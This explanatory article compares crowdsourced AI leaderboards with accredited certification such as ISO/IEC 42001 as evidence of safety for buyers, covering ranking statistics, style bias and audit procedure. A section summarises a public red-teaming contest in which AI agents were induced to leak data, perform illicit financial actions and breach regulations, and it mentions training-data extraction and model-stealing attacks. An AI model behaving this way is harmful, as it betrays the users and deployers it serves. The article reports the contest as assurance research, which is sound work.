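# Crowdsourced AI leaderboards and certified expert audits: what each can assure a buyer about safety

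## What a leaderboard rank and an audit certificate each claim

Companies, public bodies, insurers and other organisations that buy AI systems can seldom see how a developer built a model or what its internal tests found. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) points out that people outside the company bear much of the risk and have little means of examining it. Buyers therefore look for outside evidence, and vendors tend to offer two kinds. One is a rank on a leaderboard, a public table that orders AI models by score on a shared test or by users' votes. The other is a certificate, a formal statement by an independent body that a product, process or organisation meets a named standard. A hurried reader can take either to mean that an outsider has found the product safe, but in most cases the vendor has not claimed this.

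### One vendor, two statements

Suppose a vendor's sales page carries two lines: "ranked in the top five on Arena" and "certified to ISO/IEC 42001".

Arena is a website where visitors type a prompt, compare the answers of two unnamed models side by side and vote for the one they prefer. Under the listing policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a publicly available model is listed once its rating has settled, which takes at least 1,000 votes. A vendor that advertises a top-five rank is therefore claiming that, on some date, no more than four models on one of Arena's tables had a higher rating, which Arena computed mostly from visitors' votes.

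A leaderboard rank applies to one version of a model in one configuration. Arena lets the provider choose the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's question. In April 2025, a model from Meta's Llama 4 family did well on the site, but a buyer who downloaded Llama 4 that week got a different version. Arena explained in a statement that the ranked entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that it was adding the version Meta had released to the public as a separate entry (quoted in Willison, 2025).

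The line "Top five on Arena" also leaves out which ranking it refers to and on what date. Arena runs separate boards for text, search, web development and AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own), and it revises the scoring. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records a change to the agent board's "steerability" score on 30 September 2026. The old score counted only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to pass. Since July 2026, Arena has also published automated scores for new models while human votes accumulate. In October 2026, it launched an "Alignment Index" that compares 27 models on conduct relevant to safety, such as deleting files without permission.

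Arena publishes its leaderboard for everyone on its own authority, which it supports with open ranking code and a partial release of the votes. It does not invite anyone to rely on the ranking. Its *Terms of Use Agreement* offers the models' raw output "for comparison purposes only" and disclaims all warranties.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers an organisation's AI management system, meaning its policies, roles and procedures for handling AI, rather than the product it makes. In a typically worded announcement, Anthropic (2025), the developer of the Claude models, reported that it had achieved accredited certification "for our AI management system" and presented this as independent validation that it has a framework for identifying, assessing and mitigating risks. This claim is about the organisation, so it would still be true if Anthropic released a worse model, as long as the procedures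 were still in place.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its sister body the IEC write the standard, but separate certification bodies do the auditing, so the certificate's authority doesn't come from the body whose initials are on it. A further standard, ISO/IEC 42006 (2025), sets out what those certification bodies must know and do, with the stated aim of giving customers and other stakeholders confidence in the result. Accreditation bodies, in turn, oversee the certifiers. Schellman, a firm that sells certification, says it was the first ISO/IEC 42001 certifier accredited by ANAB, an American accreditation body. A buyer can also look some of this up. For example, the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) has a public entry for the ISO/IEC 42001 certification.

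"Certified" is therefore as incomplete as "top five" unless the standard is named. Schellman also audits against AIUC-1, a newer standard that an industry consortium wrote for AI agents, and an AIUC-1 certificate covers something different from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

### Benchmarks, audits and the words around them

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which testers run the same way on many models. A leaderboard can display benchmark scores, votes or a blend of the two. Evaluation is the broadest of these terms. Brundage and colleagues use it for any activity that measures, characterises or analyses an AI system or the organisation that runs it, and they reserve "verification" for checking whether a specific claim is true. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains that an evaluator usually gives a system a series of questions or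 scenarios and analyses the responses, sometimes to find out what the system can do and sometimes to check for misbehaviour.

An audit also needs criteria, the written requirements against which the auditor judges the subject. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary that certifiers share, defines testing as determining one or more characteristics of an object by a set procedure. It defines auditing as gathering information and evaluating it objectively to determine how far the object fulfils "specified requirements", which someone has to set before the audit starts. By these definitions, a benchmark run is a test, which can end with a number. It becomes part of an audit only when someone has said beforehand what result would be good enough, and for what.

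An auditor's or tester's findings can lead to a formal statement, and the terms for these statements are often confused. ISO/IEC uses "attestation" for any statement, following a decision, that someone has shown that the requirements are met. It is called a declaration when the provider makes it about its own product and certification when an independent body makes it. In accreditation, a recognised authority states that a certification body is competent and impartial enough to do its job. Accountants use "attestation" more narrowly, for an engagement on a matter or an assertion for which another party is responsible, according to a summary of the American standards by CAMICO, an insurer of accounting firms. When a vendor's security team says "attestation report", it generally means the accountants' kind, a signed opinion on whether the company has fairly stated its claims about its controls.

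People outside the standards bodies use these terms much more loosely. Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, complains that writers use auditing, impact assessment, red-teaming, evaluation and assurance so interchangeably that the words risk losing their meaning. The voluntary document that six American technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026, for example, refers to "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR, apparently treating either as acceptable. California's governor signed two laws that same month, one on standards for "independent verification organizations" and one creating a registry of evaluators, while a group of experts was still working out whether the state should define an adequate AI audit at all, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Arena tells readers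 that "anyone can audit our leaderboard", meaning that anyone can rerun the ranking code on the portion of the votes that Arena has released. That is a worthwhile check on the table's arithmetic, but a reader could easily think that somebody had audited the models.

### The three parties to assurance

An examiner provides assurance by giving someone justified confidence in a stated claim that person did not make, and is accountable for the conclusion. Accountants have defined the idea in the most detail. An Australian standard, which APESB's *Extract of Standard on Assurance Engagements ASAE 3000* (2014) reproduces, defines an assurance engagement as one in which a practitioner aims to gather sufficient appropriate evidence to express a conclusion meant to raise the confidence of intended users "other than the responsible party".

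ICAEW, the institute of chartered accountants in England and Wales, describes the roles of the three parties in that definition. The responsible party runs the operation or supplies the information at issue, the practitioner examines it and reports, and the users act on the report. Either the responsible party or the users may hire the practitioner, who has to demonstrate independence in both cases. For the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the vendor is responsible for its management system, the certification body examines it, and the buyer relies on the outcome.

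A three-party relationship is only one of five elements on ICAEW's checklist. The others are an appropriate subject matter, suitable criteria, sufficient evidence and a written report. Arena's vote table meets some of these well. It has a subject matter (the models' answers), readers, and far more evidence than most auditors collect. But it has no criteria, because visitors vote on preference, each with their own idea of a good answer. It also has no practitioner. Each voter judges one pair of answers, and Arena pools the votes and publishes a ranking. Arena can fairly take responsibility for the counting, and it did step in in the Llama 4 case, but nobody in the process concludes that a given model is fit for a given use, or signs a statement saying so. The same is true of most leaderboards.

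Under ICAEW's guidance, a practitioner who doesn't know who the users will be should accept assurance work only if a typical user can be identified, because otherwise it may be impossible to tell whether the criteria suit the users. This is also a problem for a public chatbot ranking, whose readers include hobbyists and possibly hospitals.

ISO/IEC classifies assessments as first-, second- or third-party according to who carries them out. These labels are easy to confuse with the accountants' three parties. An assessment is first-party if the provider performs it, second-party if someone with a user's interest does (such as a purchaser testing before it buys), and third-party if the assessor is independent of the provider and has no such interest. An outside consultant who acts for the provider and under its control is still doing first-party work, so a vendor that writes "externally tested"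 may be describing a first-party assessment.

According to ISO/IEC, a statement of conformity, such as a certificate, conveys assurance that the object fulfils the requirements, but this assurance "does not, of itself, provide contractual or other legal guarantees".

### Three kinds of data from the public

An evaluation is "crowdsourced" if members of the public, rather than appointed examiners, supply its prompts, votes, attacks or results. These are different kinds of evidence, so a buyer who sees the word should find out which kind the evaluation used.

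Votes between anonymous answers, as on Arena, record what people liked when they did not know whose model they were reading.

Organisers of public attack competitions invite anyone to try to make a model break its rules, and they log the attempts that work. This is a form of red-teaming, or adversarial testing, which Bogen says can serve two aims. To discover harms that nobody foresaw, organisers need a broad set of testers with free rein in realistic scenarios. To test whether a particular safeguard holds, they may do better with specialists, and perhaps with fixed definitions and protocols. An open contest looks better suited to discovery. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, whoever found it, but a contest in which nobody succeeds is much weaker evidence that none exists, since it shows only that these entrants failed under these rules in the time they had.

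Volunteers also run benchmarks and submit the results. The clearest current example is on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. In February, InfoQ (2026) reported on a feature there that lets any user propose a score for any model. According to Hugging Face's documentation for the feature, *Evaluation Results*, the volunteer submits a small file to the model's page as a pull request, a proposed change that others can see and discuss. The score then appears on the page with a "community" badge and feeds into the benchmark's leaderboard. The file must name the benchmark and the task and give a value, but notes on how the volunteer ran the test and a link to the logs are optional.

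Results can also carry a "verified" badge. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* describes the corresponding data field as showing whether a result "has been independently verified", but the badge requires only a valid cryptographic token showing that the evaluation ran on Hugging Face's own computing service with a particular software package. The token is good evidence that the run took place as described, but no evidence that the benchmark suits a buyer's purpose. InfoQ adds that a model's authors can close these requests or hide results on their own models, though the site keeps a versioned history of who changed what, so readers who check it could notice.

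### Who produced the evidence, and what did they promise?

Arguments about leaderboards and audits often confuse two questions: who produced the evidence (a crowd or experts), and what the publisher promised based on it (a score or a conclusion against criteria). They are easy to confuse because experts stand behind certificates and crowds behind the best-known leaderboard. The table separates the two questions because evidence can come from experts without being certified.

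| | A score or finding | A conclusion against stated criteria |
|---|---|---|
| **Evidence from a crowd** | Vote leaderboard (Arena) | Almost nothing at present |
| **Evidence from experts** | Expert-run public benchmark (ARC Prize); evaluator's research report on what a model can do | Accredited certificate (ISO/IEC 42001) |

People overlook the lower left cell, where experts rather than a crowd publish the leaderboard. ARC Prize's *Terms and Conditions* describe a nonprofit that advances AI research "through benchmarks & prizes". Its staff are specialists and its tests may be excellent, but a high score on one of them does not certify anything.

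Evaluators' research reports are harder to place in the table. Buck Shlegeris, of the nonprofit Redwood Research, distinguishes fact generation, such as testing whether a model can do something dangerous, from evidence analysis, which means weighing existing facts to judge risk. He classes the dangerous-capability tests of METR (a nonprofit evaluator) and the UK's AI Security Institute as fact generation, and METR's review of a risk report by Anthropic as evidence analysis. Most evaluators' reports of tests belong on the left of the table. A review like METR's moves to the right to the extent that somebody fixed the criteria beforehand. Shlegeris finds it odd that writers conflate the two activities so often, and he names *Frontier AI Auditing* as an example. *Frontier AI Auditing* does define an audit to include both evaluating systems and verifying claims. His distinction is more useful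 to a buyer, because a report of careful measurements may contain no judgement to rely on.

A crowdsourced attack competition could also provide the evidence for a certificate. The organiser could announce a pass mark in advance, and an independent body could sign a conclusion based on the result and take responsibility for it.

People use a leaderboard to compare models, and a rank is relative. Some model comes first even if every model on the list is unsafe, and a model that hasn't changed can drop three places in a week because competitors have released better ones. Certification supports reliance on one supplier. A company either meets the requirements within the stated scope or does not, so a buyer can't use the certificates to tell which of two certified vendors is better. The rules for removal reflect this difference. Arena takes a model off the board if, for example, the provider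 withdraws access within 30 days of launch. A certification body can withdraw a certificate if the holder no longer meets the requirements.

There are roughly four positions on which kind of evidence deserves trust. Arena, speaking for open evaluation, argues that public methods and data let outsiders check a ranking for themselves. Certifiers argue that buyers want the organisation examined. Avani Desai, the chief executive of Schellman, says in Schellman's *New Report* (2026) that customers and regulators now "want proof that governance is working", though her firm sells that proof. Brundage and colleagues think that meaningful assurance about the most capable systems requires specialist auditors with deep access to non-public information. Sceptics doubt that any of this amounts to assurance yet. Some are concerned that test results may not carry over to conditions outside the test, as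 researchers told NPR, and others have doubts about the institutions that provide assurance. Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, expects auditors who compete for clients to favour speed and low cost over safety, and Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* starts from the premise that assurers must earn trust in their impartiality and competence.

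## The case for open, crowdsourced evaluation

In 2023, Arena's founders were building their own language model and concluded that they could no longer judge a chatbot's quality well enough from public benchmarks, so they turned to the public for evaluations. ZDNet Korea, summarising a paper by Sam Hind of the University of Manchester, gives the example of GPQA, a test of expert-level questions. AI systems' scores on it rose from 31% in 2023 to 87% in 2025, and a test that most new models do well on is of little use for comparing them.

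The founders also asked experts to do the judging, but Ion Stoica, one of the three founders, recalls that almost all of the experts said they had no time. AI models could have judged other models at almost any scale and explained their verdicts, but they favoured long answers and were weak on mathematics and reasoning. The founders therefore turned to ordinary users. In September 2026, Arena also reported that AI judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do. Arena was called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena before it took its present name in January 2026.

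Anastasios Angelopoulos, Arena's chief executive, also supports open evaluation on principle. According to ZDNet Korea, he thinks the world is moving away from experts as the final judges of everything, and that people can have a worthwhile opinion without a doctorate. Arena says in its *FAQ* that it believes the best evaluations reflect "real-world diversity and lived experience, not just expert opinion". In *$100M in eight months*, a post about the company's revenue, Angelopoulos compares voting on the site to democracy and calls it "the mechanism that allows us to represent people".

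This argument is convincing when the question is which answer a person finds more useful, since no expert knows that better than the person who asked. It is much less convincing when the person may be unable to tell that an answer is wrong, as with a drug dose. The comparison with democracy is loose because Arena's voters are simply the people who choose to take part. The founders expected mostly enthusiasts and researchers, and about a quarter of users work in software, according to Latent Space's *[State of Evals] LMArena's $1.7B Vision*, the notes to an interview with Angelopoulos.

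The founders nonetheless have large ambitions for the method. Midha, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Leaderboards*, discuss whether the best way to test models is to "put them in front of millions of users and let them vote", and they present real-time testing as a foundation for mission-critical AI. (Anjney Midha was then a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in Arena.)

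Supporters' main technical argument is that the prompts are fresh. A fixed benchmark's questions can end up in a model's training data, so a high score may reflect memorised answers. On Arena, visitors write the questions as they go, and there is no answer key to memorise. Latent Space's notes describe the hoped-for result as "constantly fresh, immune to overfitting". Overfitting means doing well on a test by fitting its particular items.

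Fresh prompts protect against memorised answers better than a fixed test does, but "immune" is too strong a word. Visitors repeat one another's prompts, so Arena keeps only a limited number of votes on the most common ones, a step that removed around 10% of all votes when Arena described it in July 2025. A developer can also tune a model to voters' tastes without having seen any of the prompts, as the customised Llama 4 entry suggests.

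### From a vote to a score

According to Arena's *How It Works*, visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote, and the site then reveals which models wrote them. Arena draws a new pair after each vote. Visitors can also choose the two models themselves, but Arena leaves those votes out of the ranking because the voters know the models' names.

The vote is blind only if voters don't know which models they are comparing, so Arena discards conversations in which the user tries to make a model identify itself. These accounted for less than 4% of votes in July 2025. Since September 2025, Arena has also dropped votes from people whose voting looks statistically anomalous, because it considers their choices arbitrary.

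Arena then has to turn millions of separate choices into one table. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model for paired comparisons that resembles the Elo ratings of chess players. Each AI model gets a rating, R, and the chance that a voter prefers model A's answer to model B's depends only on the gap between the two ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If the ratings are equal, the exponent is 0, 10 to the power 0 is 1, and A's chance of winning is 1/2. If A leads by 100 points, the exponent is −0.25, 10 to that power is about 0.56, and A's chance is 1/1.56, or about 64%. A 20-point lead gives A about a 53% chance, so its answer still loses nearly half the time. Only the gap between ratings matters, so a rating of 1,500 has to be compared with another rating to be meaningful.

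Arena's software calculates the ratings by finding the set that best accounts for the votes people cast. This lets Arena compare models that have rarely or never been matched against each other. If A gets 64% of the votes against B, and B gets 64% against C, then A is rated 200 points above C, and the formula predicts that A would get 76% of the votes against C. This prediction assumes that the models can be ranked in a single order. If voters preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of ratings could reproduce their choices.

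A lead in the table may also be due to chance. Suppose two models have been compared in 1,000 votes. The usual 95% margin of error on a vote share near one half is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or about 3 percentage points. A model that won 53% of those votes, a 20-point lead, could plausibly have a true share from just under 50% to 56%. That range includes an even split, so the votes do not establish the lead. They are enough to establish a 100-point lead, because the range around its 64% share runs from 61% to 67%.

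The same arithmetic gives the number of head-to-head votes at which a lead of a given size just clears its own margin of error.

| Lead in points | Expected share of votes | Head-to-head votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64% | about 45 |
| 20 | 53% | about 1,160 |
| 7 | 51% | about 9,500 |

The last row comes from Arena's text board, which showed 9,241,799 votes and 427 models on 22 November 2026 (Arena, 2026). The leader, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, was rated 1,527, 7 points ahead of Gemini 4 Argon. Voters should therefore prefer the leader's answer to Argon's about 51 times in 100. Arena doesn't need 9,500 direct comparisons between the two models to tell them apart, because each rating also uses votes against every other opponent. But most buyers would not notice a difference that small, even if it is real.

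This is why advocates emphasize scale. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so halving it takes four times as many. No panel of experts could cast the more than 82 million votes that Arena had collected across all its boards by June 2026, when it had over 10 million visitors a month, according to Angelopoulos.

A large pool of votes can also be divided by difficulty and subject. In November 2025 Arena introduced an expert board, limited to the hardest and most specific prompts (about 5.5% of the total), and eight boards for occupational fields, including medicine and healthcare. These boards partly answer the complaint that casual questions outweigh serious ones, but each has fewer votes and therefore wider margins of error. Arena also selects the expert prompts by their depth and specificity, so the people voting on them may not be experts.

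Since November 2025, Arena has published a "rank spread" beside each rank, showing the best and worst positions that the margins of error allow. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose entire range lies above its own. Its worst is one plus the number of other models whose range reaches above the bottom of its own. Suppose, for illustration, that every rating on the November text board had a margin of 5 points either way. Gemini 4 Carbon's spread would then be first to second, and Gemini 4 Argon's would be first to fourth, because two models rated 1,512 could be ahead of it. A vendor quoting only "number two" from that board would omit the spread, which is more informative than the rank.

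The spread reflects only chance variation in which votes came in. It doesn't account for voters who differ from the buyer's staff or who favor the wrong qualities in an answer.

### Adjusting for the way an answer looks

Arena's operators found early on that voters respond to presentation. In August 2024 LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, asked in *Does style matter?* why the small model GPT-4o-mini did so well and why Claude ranked so low when people spoke highly of it. When the group controlled for answer length and markdown formatting (headings, lists and bold type), the ranking changed.

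The adjustment adds terms to the gap between two ratings in the Bradley–Terry formula. One term is the difference in length between the two answers, multiplied by a coefficient that the software estimates from the votes. Suppose that A leads B by 20 points without the adjustment, and that 15 of those points come from A's usually longer answers. The adjusted lead would be 5 points, and A's expected share of the votes against B, if both wrote at the same length, would fall from 53% to just under 51%.

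*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) applies the same idea to a benchmark with an automated judge. It estimates which answer the judge would have preferred if both had been the same length. This correction made it harder for developers to raise their scores by making models wordier, and it increased the benchmark's correlation with Arena's ranking from 0.94 to 0.98.

LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later extended the method to the number of emojis and to how positive or negative an answer sounds. Arena concedes that the analysis is observational and that cheerful answers may also tend to be better. The same could be true of length, so the adjustment may take away credit that a model earned by writing at length when the question needed it. The right correction may also vary by task. In August 2025 Arena found that style affected votes on its search board differently than in ordinary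 chat, and it went back to unadjusted scores there while it studied the difference.

Well-written wrong answers are a harder problem for crowdsourced evaluation than long ones. *Style Over Substance* (2025) reports that judges rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Rating answers on several separate dimensions instead of giving one overall score noticeably improved evaluations by language models, especially on factual accuracy, but did not significantly improve evaluations by a crowd. Many people in the crowd seem to have missed the errors, and no statistical correction for style can recover a judgement that voters never made. Since July 2026, Arena has addressed this problem with a leaderboard that takes into account the factual accuracy of responses as well as votes.

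### Showing the working

Advocates of open evaluation accept that their methods will contain mistakes and want outsiders to be able to find them. In December 2025, LMArena released the software behind its leaderboards as a free package called Arena-Rank. Its announcement includes a short program that downloads a public set of votes, fits the ratings and prints the top ten models with their margins of error. In April 2026, Arena released the full history of its leaderboards, so a reader can check how long a vendor's model stayed at number one.

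The company also publishes a dated log of changes to its method, which records some of its own errors. From March 2026 Arena turned 10% of ordinary one-to-one chats into contests between two models, which brought in longer and harder prompts. By May it had noticed that people voting in these contests favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had already been talking to. Arena added a term to the formula for each bias and announced the change. Advocates of open evaluation have this kind of conduct in mind, and a buyer can read the full account without asking permission.

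The operator still decides what to look for and what to release. Arena, for instance, withholds full conversation logs for privacy and methodological reasons. Outsiders have also objected to practices that Arena does not regard as errors, especially its private testing of unreleased model variants, which Arena defends as open to any developer.

Votes from a second crowd would check a ranking better than a reanalysis of the same votes. Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, runs a rival ranking that also uses Bradley–Terry. Like Arena, it controls for length and formatting, and it also controls for loading time (Scale AI, *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, 2025). If two sites with different visitors rank models in the same order, a buyer has more reason to believe that order. Agreement would not rule out a weakness that both crowds share, such as poor fact-checking.

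Open rankings also keep up with the market. Arena added Gemini 4 Argon to its text board on 30 September 2026, and a newer model overtook it within eight weeks. A buyer choosing between this autumn's models needs current evidence, which a live ranking can provide sooner than a report that takes months to write. In June 2026 Arena also began ranking agents on what they do during real tasks, and in October its Alignment Index extended this to their conduct.

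### Inviting the public to attack

The case for a crowd is different in security testing, where one person with an unusual idea can expose a weakness that a thousand others missed. The organiser isn't counting votes, and so wants variety among the entrants far more than agreement.

In *Security challenges in AI agent deployment*, Zou, Lin and colleagues report on what they call the largest public red-teaming competition up to that time. The study is on the website of the UK's AI Security Institute. The organisers placed 22 frontier AI agents in 44 realistic scenarios, and members of the public tried to make the agents break the policies they were supposed to follow. An attempt succeeded if, for example, an agent gave out data without authorisation, carried out an illicit financial action or breached a regulation. Entrants made 1.8 million attempts, and more than 60,000 succeeded.

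That is about one attempt in 30. This figure doesn't measure how often agents fail in normal use, since every entrant was trying to cause a failure and the total pools agents and scenarios of differing difficulty. It is still a concern, because an attacker needs only one success and can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1-in-30 chance of success, someone who made 10 attempts would succeed at least once about 29% of the time, and someone who made 100 would do so about 97% of the time.

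The follow-up test was closer to that situation. Zou and colleagues selected the attacks with the greatest impact, made them into a benchmark and ran it on 19 models. Within 10 to 100 queries, nearly all the agents broke policy on most of the behaviours tested. Attacks that worked on one model often worked on others, so a buyer who changes supplier after an incident may not be much safer.

They also found only a limited correlation between an agent's resistance to attack and its size, its capability or the amount of computation it used while answering. A high rank for answers on a general leaderboard therefore gives a buyer little reason to expect a model to resist attack. The evidence for this came from a crowd doing a different job from ranking answers.

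The successful attacks show that the weaknesses were real and widespread, but the totals can't show whether a hired team with the same agents and the same time would have found as much. The organisers turned the attacks into a fixed benchmark, so they can compare later models on equal terms, but developers can prepare for attacks they have already seen. If the founders' argument about fresh prompts is right, such contests should be repeated.

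### Legal protection and somewhere to report

People who enter a competition have the organiser's permission to attack the system being tested. A researcher who tests a commercial product on their own initiative may not have permission, and could be sued or lose access to the product. Advocates of outside testing therefore ask for "safe harbors", which are legal and technical protections for people who look for flaws in good faith.

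Many speakers at an October 2024 workshop convened by researchers from Stanford, MIT, Princeton and Humane Intelligence supported having outsiders evaluate AI systems. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) summarises the talks. Rumman Chowdhury, then chief executive of Humane Intelligence, objected that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", and argued that outside evaluators can bring more depth and breadth as well as independence. Deb Raji, a researcher who has worked as an auditor, said that AI auditors lack protection against retaliation.

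Advocates of open evaluation believe that independent researchers find flaws that hired examiners miss. This is plausible because a company decides what its contractors examine and for how long, while an outsider can pursue an odd result for months. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, described attacks that made a model reveal personal information from its training data, and others that stole parts of a commercial model. These examples are serious, but to prove the general claim, someone would have to have both groups examine the same system and compare what they found.

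Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council thought that existing law gave some protection to people who test software for security holes, but that it needed to explicitly cover other AI risks, including bias, discrimination, toxicity and harmful outputs. Without that, a researcher who shows that a hiring tool discriminates might face more legal risk than one who shows that it leaks passwords. He said that examples of research abandoned for fear of liability would help persuade lawmakers, which suggests that advocates still had too few of them in 2024.

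Researchers also need somewhere to report their findings. Carlini began his career testing software for weaknesses, a field with settled rules about whom to tell and when. With AI, he said, he did little more than write a paper and put it online. If a flaw is in a model that other companies build on, it affects all of their products too, and it was not clear whether he should tell the developer, those companies or both. A buyer who has built a service on someone else's model may therefore be the last to hear about a flaw in it.

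Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face presented a scheme called coordinated flaw disclosure, which adapts the reporting system that software companies use. Software reports usually concern a breach that engineers can reproduce, but people often disagree about whether an AI system's output is unfair or harmful, so the scheme includes a process for adjudicating reports. The scheme's scope also changes as people find new uses for a system, because a flaw may lie in a use the developer never planned for.

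Companies already run some programmes of this kind. Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, which organises rewards for people who report flaws, said that its programmes had reduced participants' legal risk and made AI models safer, though HackerOne makes money from them. Jonathan Spring of CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, included a published vulnerability disclosure policy among his goals for secure design. A buyer can check for such a policy in a few minutes, and without one, outside researchers have no clear way to warn the vendor about flaws.

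Lama Ahmad, who led red-teaming at OpenAI, told the workshop that her company used outside testers, specialist assessors and independent research, and that all three were necessary. She added that the number of outside evaluators was rising, but there was no clear framework for judging which of them were trustworthy, and on which subjects. Such a framework would help companies decide which reports to act on and help buyers decide which to believe.

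## The case for accredited certification

Standards bodies and assurance firms say they have spent decades building the kind of framework that Lama Ahmad found missing. They say a buyer should ask which written criteria an examiner used, whether the examiner has shown it can apply them, how it handles conflicts of interest, and who could revoke its standing for bad work. Accountants make the same case for themselves. A practitioner quoted in National Law Review's *Accountants play a critical role in building trust in AI* calls accountancy "a regulated profession grounded in trust", with established standards and tools for checking quality.

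Avani Desai of Schellman gives the fullest recent version of the argument in *Schellman CEO* (2026), an article for *Fortune*. She criticises the White House accord for calling for independent assessments without defining who may carry them out or what independence requires. Two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour, and businesses and regulators wouldn't know how much confidence to place in either. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses, so the rule she recommends would bring the firm customers.

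She gives the example of a developer that hires a firm to evaluate its safety controls. The firm agrees to a narrow scope, runs its tests and issues a favourable report. If the firm also helped design the controls, it has assessed its own work. If the main risks fall outside the scope, customers may mistake a limited finding for an endorsement of the whole system. The example is more persuasive than a story about a corrupt auditor because the buyer can be misled without anyone lying.

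Desai wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships before they start, use defined criteria, explain their methods and submit to independent quality review. She recommends accreditation "where appropriate", as another way to verify competence and impartiality. She thinks the hardest moment comes when an assessor finds a serious vulnerability and the developer disputes it or presses for a narrower scope. Accreditation could plausibly help here, but only if the accrediting body would notice an assessor giving in to a client. The assessor would then risk losing the accreditation it needs for all its other clients.

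She also concedes that people who understand model behaviour and people who understand internal controls are both necessary, and that neither kind of expertise qualifies someone to assess every aspect of an AI system. For a buyer, a firm's accreditation to audit management systems is therefore good evidence that it can do that work, but very little evidence of whether its staff could find a dangerous flaw in a model.

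### The chain above an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

The certification bodies that issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates work under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for bodies that certify management systems of any kind, including those for quality, information security and AI. Accreditation bodies such as ANAB check certification bodies against that standard and evaluate one another under international recognition agreements.

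A certification body can suspend, withdraw or reduce the scope of a client's certificate, and an accreditation body can do much the same to a certification body's accreditation. Certifiers mostly have this oversight in mind when they say that their conclusions deserve more trust than a consultant's letter, which anyone can write.

ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to every kind of management system, so it does not specify what an auditor of AI has to know. ISO and the IEC filled this gap with ISO/IEC 42006, which accreditation bodies can use as criteria, according to the summary by ISO/IEC (2025). They justify the extra rules on the grounds that AI raises particular difficulties over ethics, data quality, risk and transparency.

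The contents list shows that ISO/IEC added several pages on the technical competence of a certifier's staff, and others on conflicts of interest, outsourcing and the use of outside experts. The largest share of the additions covers the length of the audit. A binding annex on audit time and a second annex of worked examples take up 14 of the document's 31 pages. Audit time is worth this much attention because certifiers compete for clients, and the easiest way to undercut a rival is to send fewer people for fewer days.

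According to Sensiba, an American accounting firm that certifies to ISO/IEC 42001, ANAB granted its first accreditation for that standard in September 2024 and accredited Sensiba in May 2025. ISO and the IEC didn't publish ISO/IEC 42006, which sets AI-specific rules for certifiers, until July 2025. Accredited certifiers therefore examined AI management systems for about ten months without these rules in final form. The early certificates still have some value because ISO/IEC 17021-1 applied throughout, but a buyer looking at one can reasonably ask whether the certifier has since moved to ISO/IEC 42006.

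### One certification, from application to renewal

Suppose that a company with 200 employees sells a customer-service chatbot. It develops the chatbot in one office and supports customers from two others.

The company applies to a certification body and proposes a scope, which largely determines the certificate's value. If the company leaves out the development office, the auditors will examine how the company supports the chatbot but not how the company builds it, and the certificate can still truthfully name ISO/IEC 42001.

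Once the two sides have agreed on the scope, the certifier decides how much time the audit needs and whether to visit all three offices or only a sample. ISO/IEC 42006 covers both questions, as well as companies that run several management systems, such as one for AI and another for information security. The certifier then sets the objectives and criteria, picks a team and draws up a plan. Some of the work may be remote, so a buyer shouldn't assume that an auditor visited every office.

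ISO/IEC 42006 adds little to the audit procedure. Its clauses on conducting audits, deciding on certification, surveillance and recertification are so short that they all begin on the same page, because the general standard already covers these steps. The procedure is therefore much the same as for a quality or security certificate, and usually has two stages.

In the first stage, the auditors read the company's documents, including its AI policy, risk assessments and list of responsibilities, and judge whether the company is ready for a full audit. In the second, they interview staff and look for evidence that people do what the documents require. If the policy calls for an impact assessment before each release of the chatbot, an auditor might pick the last four releases and ask for their assessments.

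Suppose the company can produce only three. The auditor records a nonconformity, a failure to meet a requirement, and the company has to find the cause and correct it. Certifiers usually separate major nonconformities, which cast doubt on whether the system works at all, from minor ones. A major one normally holds up the certificate until the certifier has seen the correction, but a credible plan may be enough for a minor one. A company may therefore receive its certificate while it still has several known faults.

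The auditors then recommend a result, but by custom the decision is made by someone at the certification body who reviews the file and took no part in the audit. The audit team has spent days with the client's staff and may find it awkward to refuse them, whereas the reviewer has only the evidence to consider. However, the reviewer still works for the certification body, which the client pays.

ISO/IEC 42006 also has clauses on appeals and complaints. A client can appeal if the certifier refuses a certificate. Complaints are more useful to a buyer, because a customer who discovers that a certified vendor ignores its own procedures can report this to the certifier, which has reason to investigate.

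A management-system certificate usually lasts three years. About once a year, the certifier returns for a surveillance audit, which is shorter than the first audit and covers only part of the system. The certifier does a fuller recertification audit before the certificate expires, and can also hold a special audit between scheduled ones. An AI developer may release several models between annual visits, and the certificate stays in force through all of them as long as the company keeps following its procedures.

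### SOC 2: an accountant's opinion on controls

Many buyers will already have seen a SOC 2 report, because software vendors have long used them to answer questions about security. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the US professional body for accountants, writes the criteria for these reports. Accountants writing to California's privacy regulator, the CPPA, defined a SOC 2 examination as a report on a service organisation's controls relevant to security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy.

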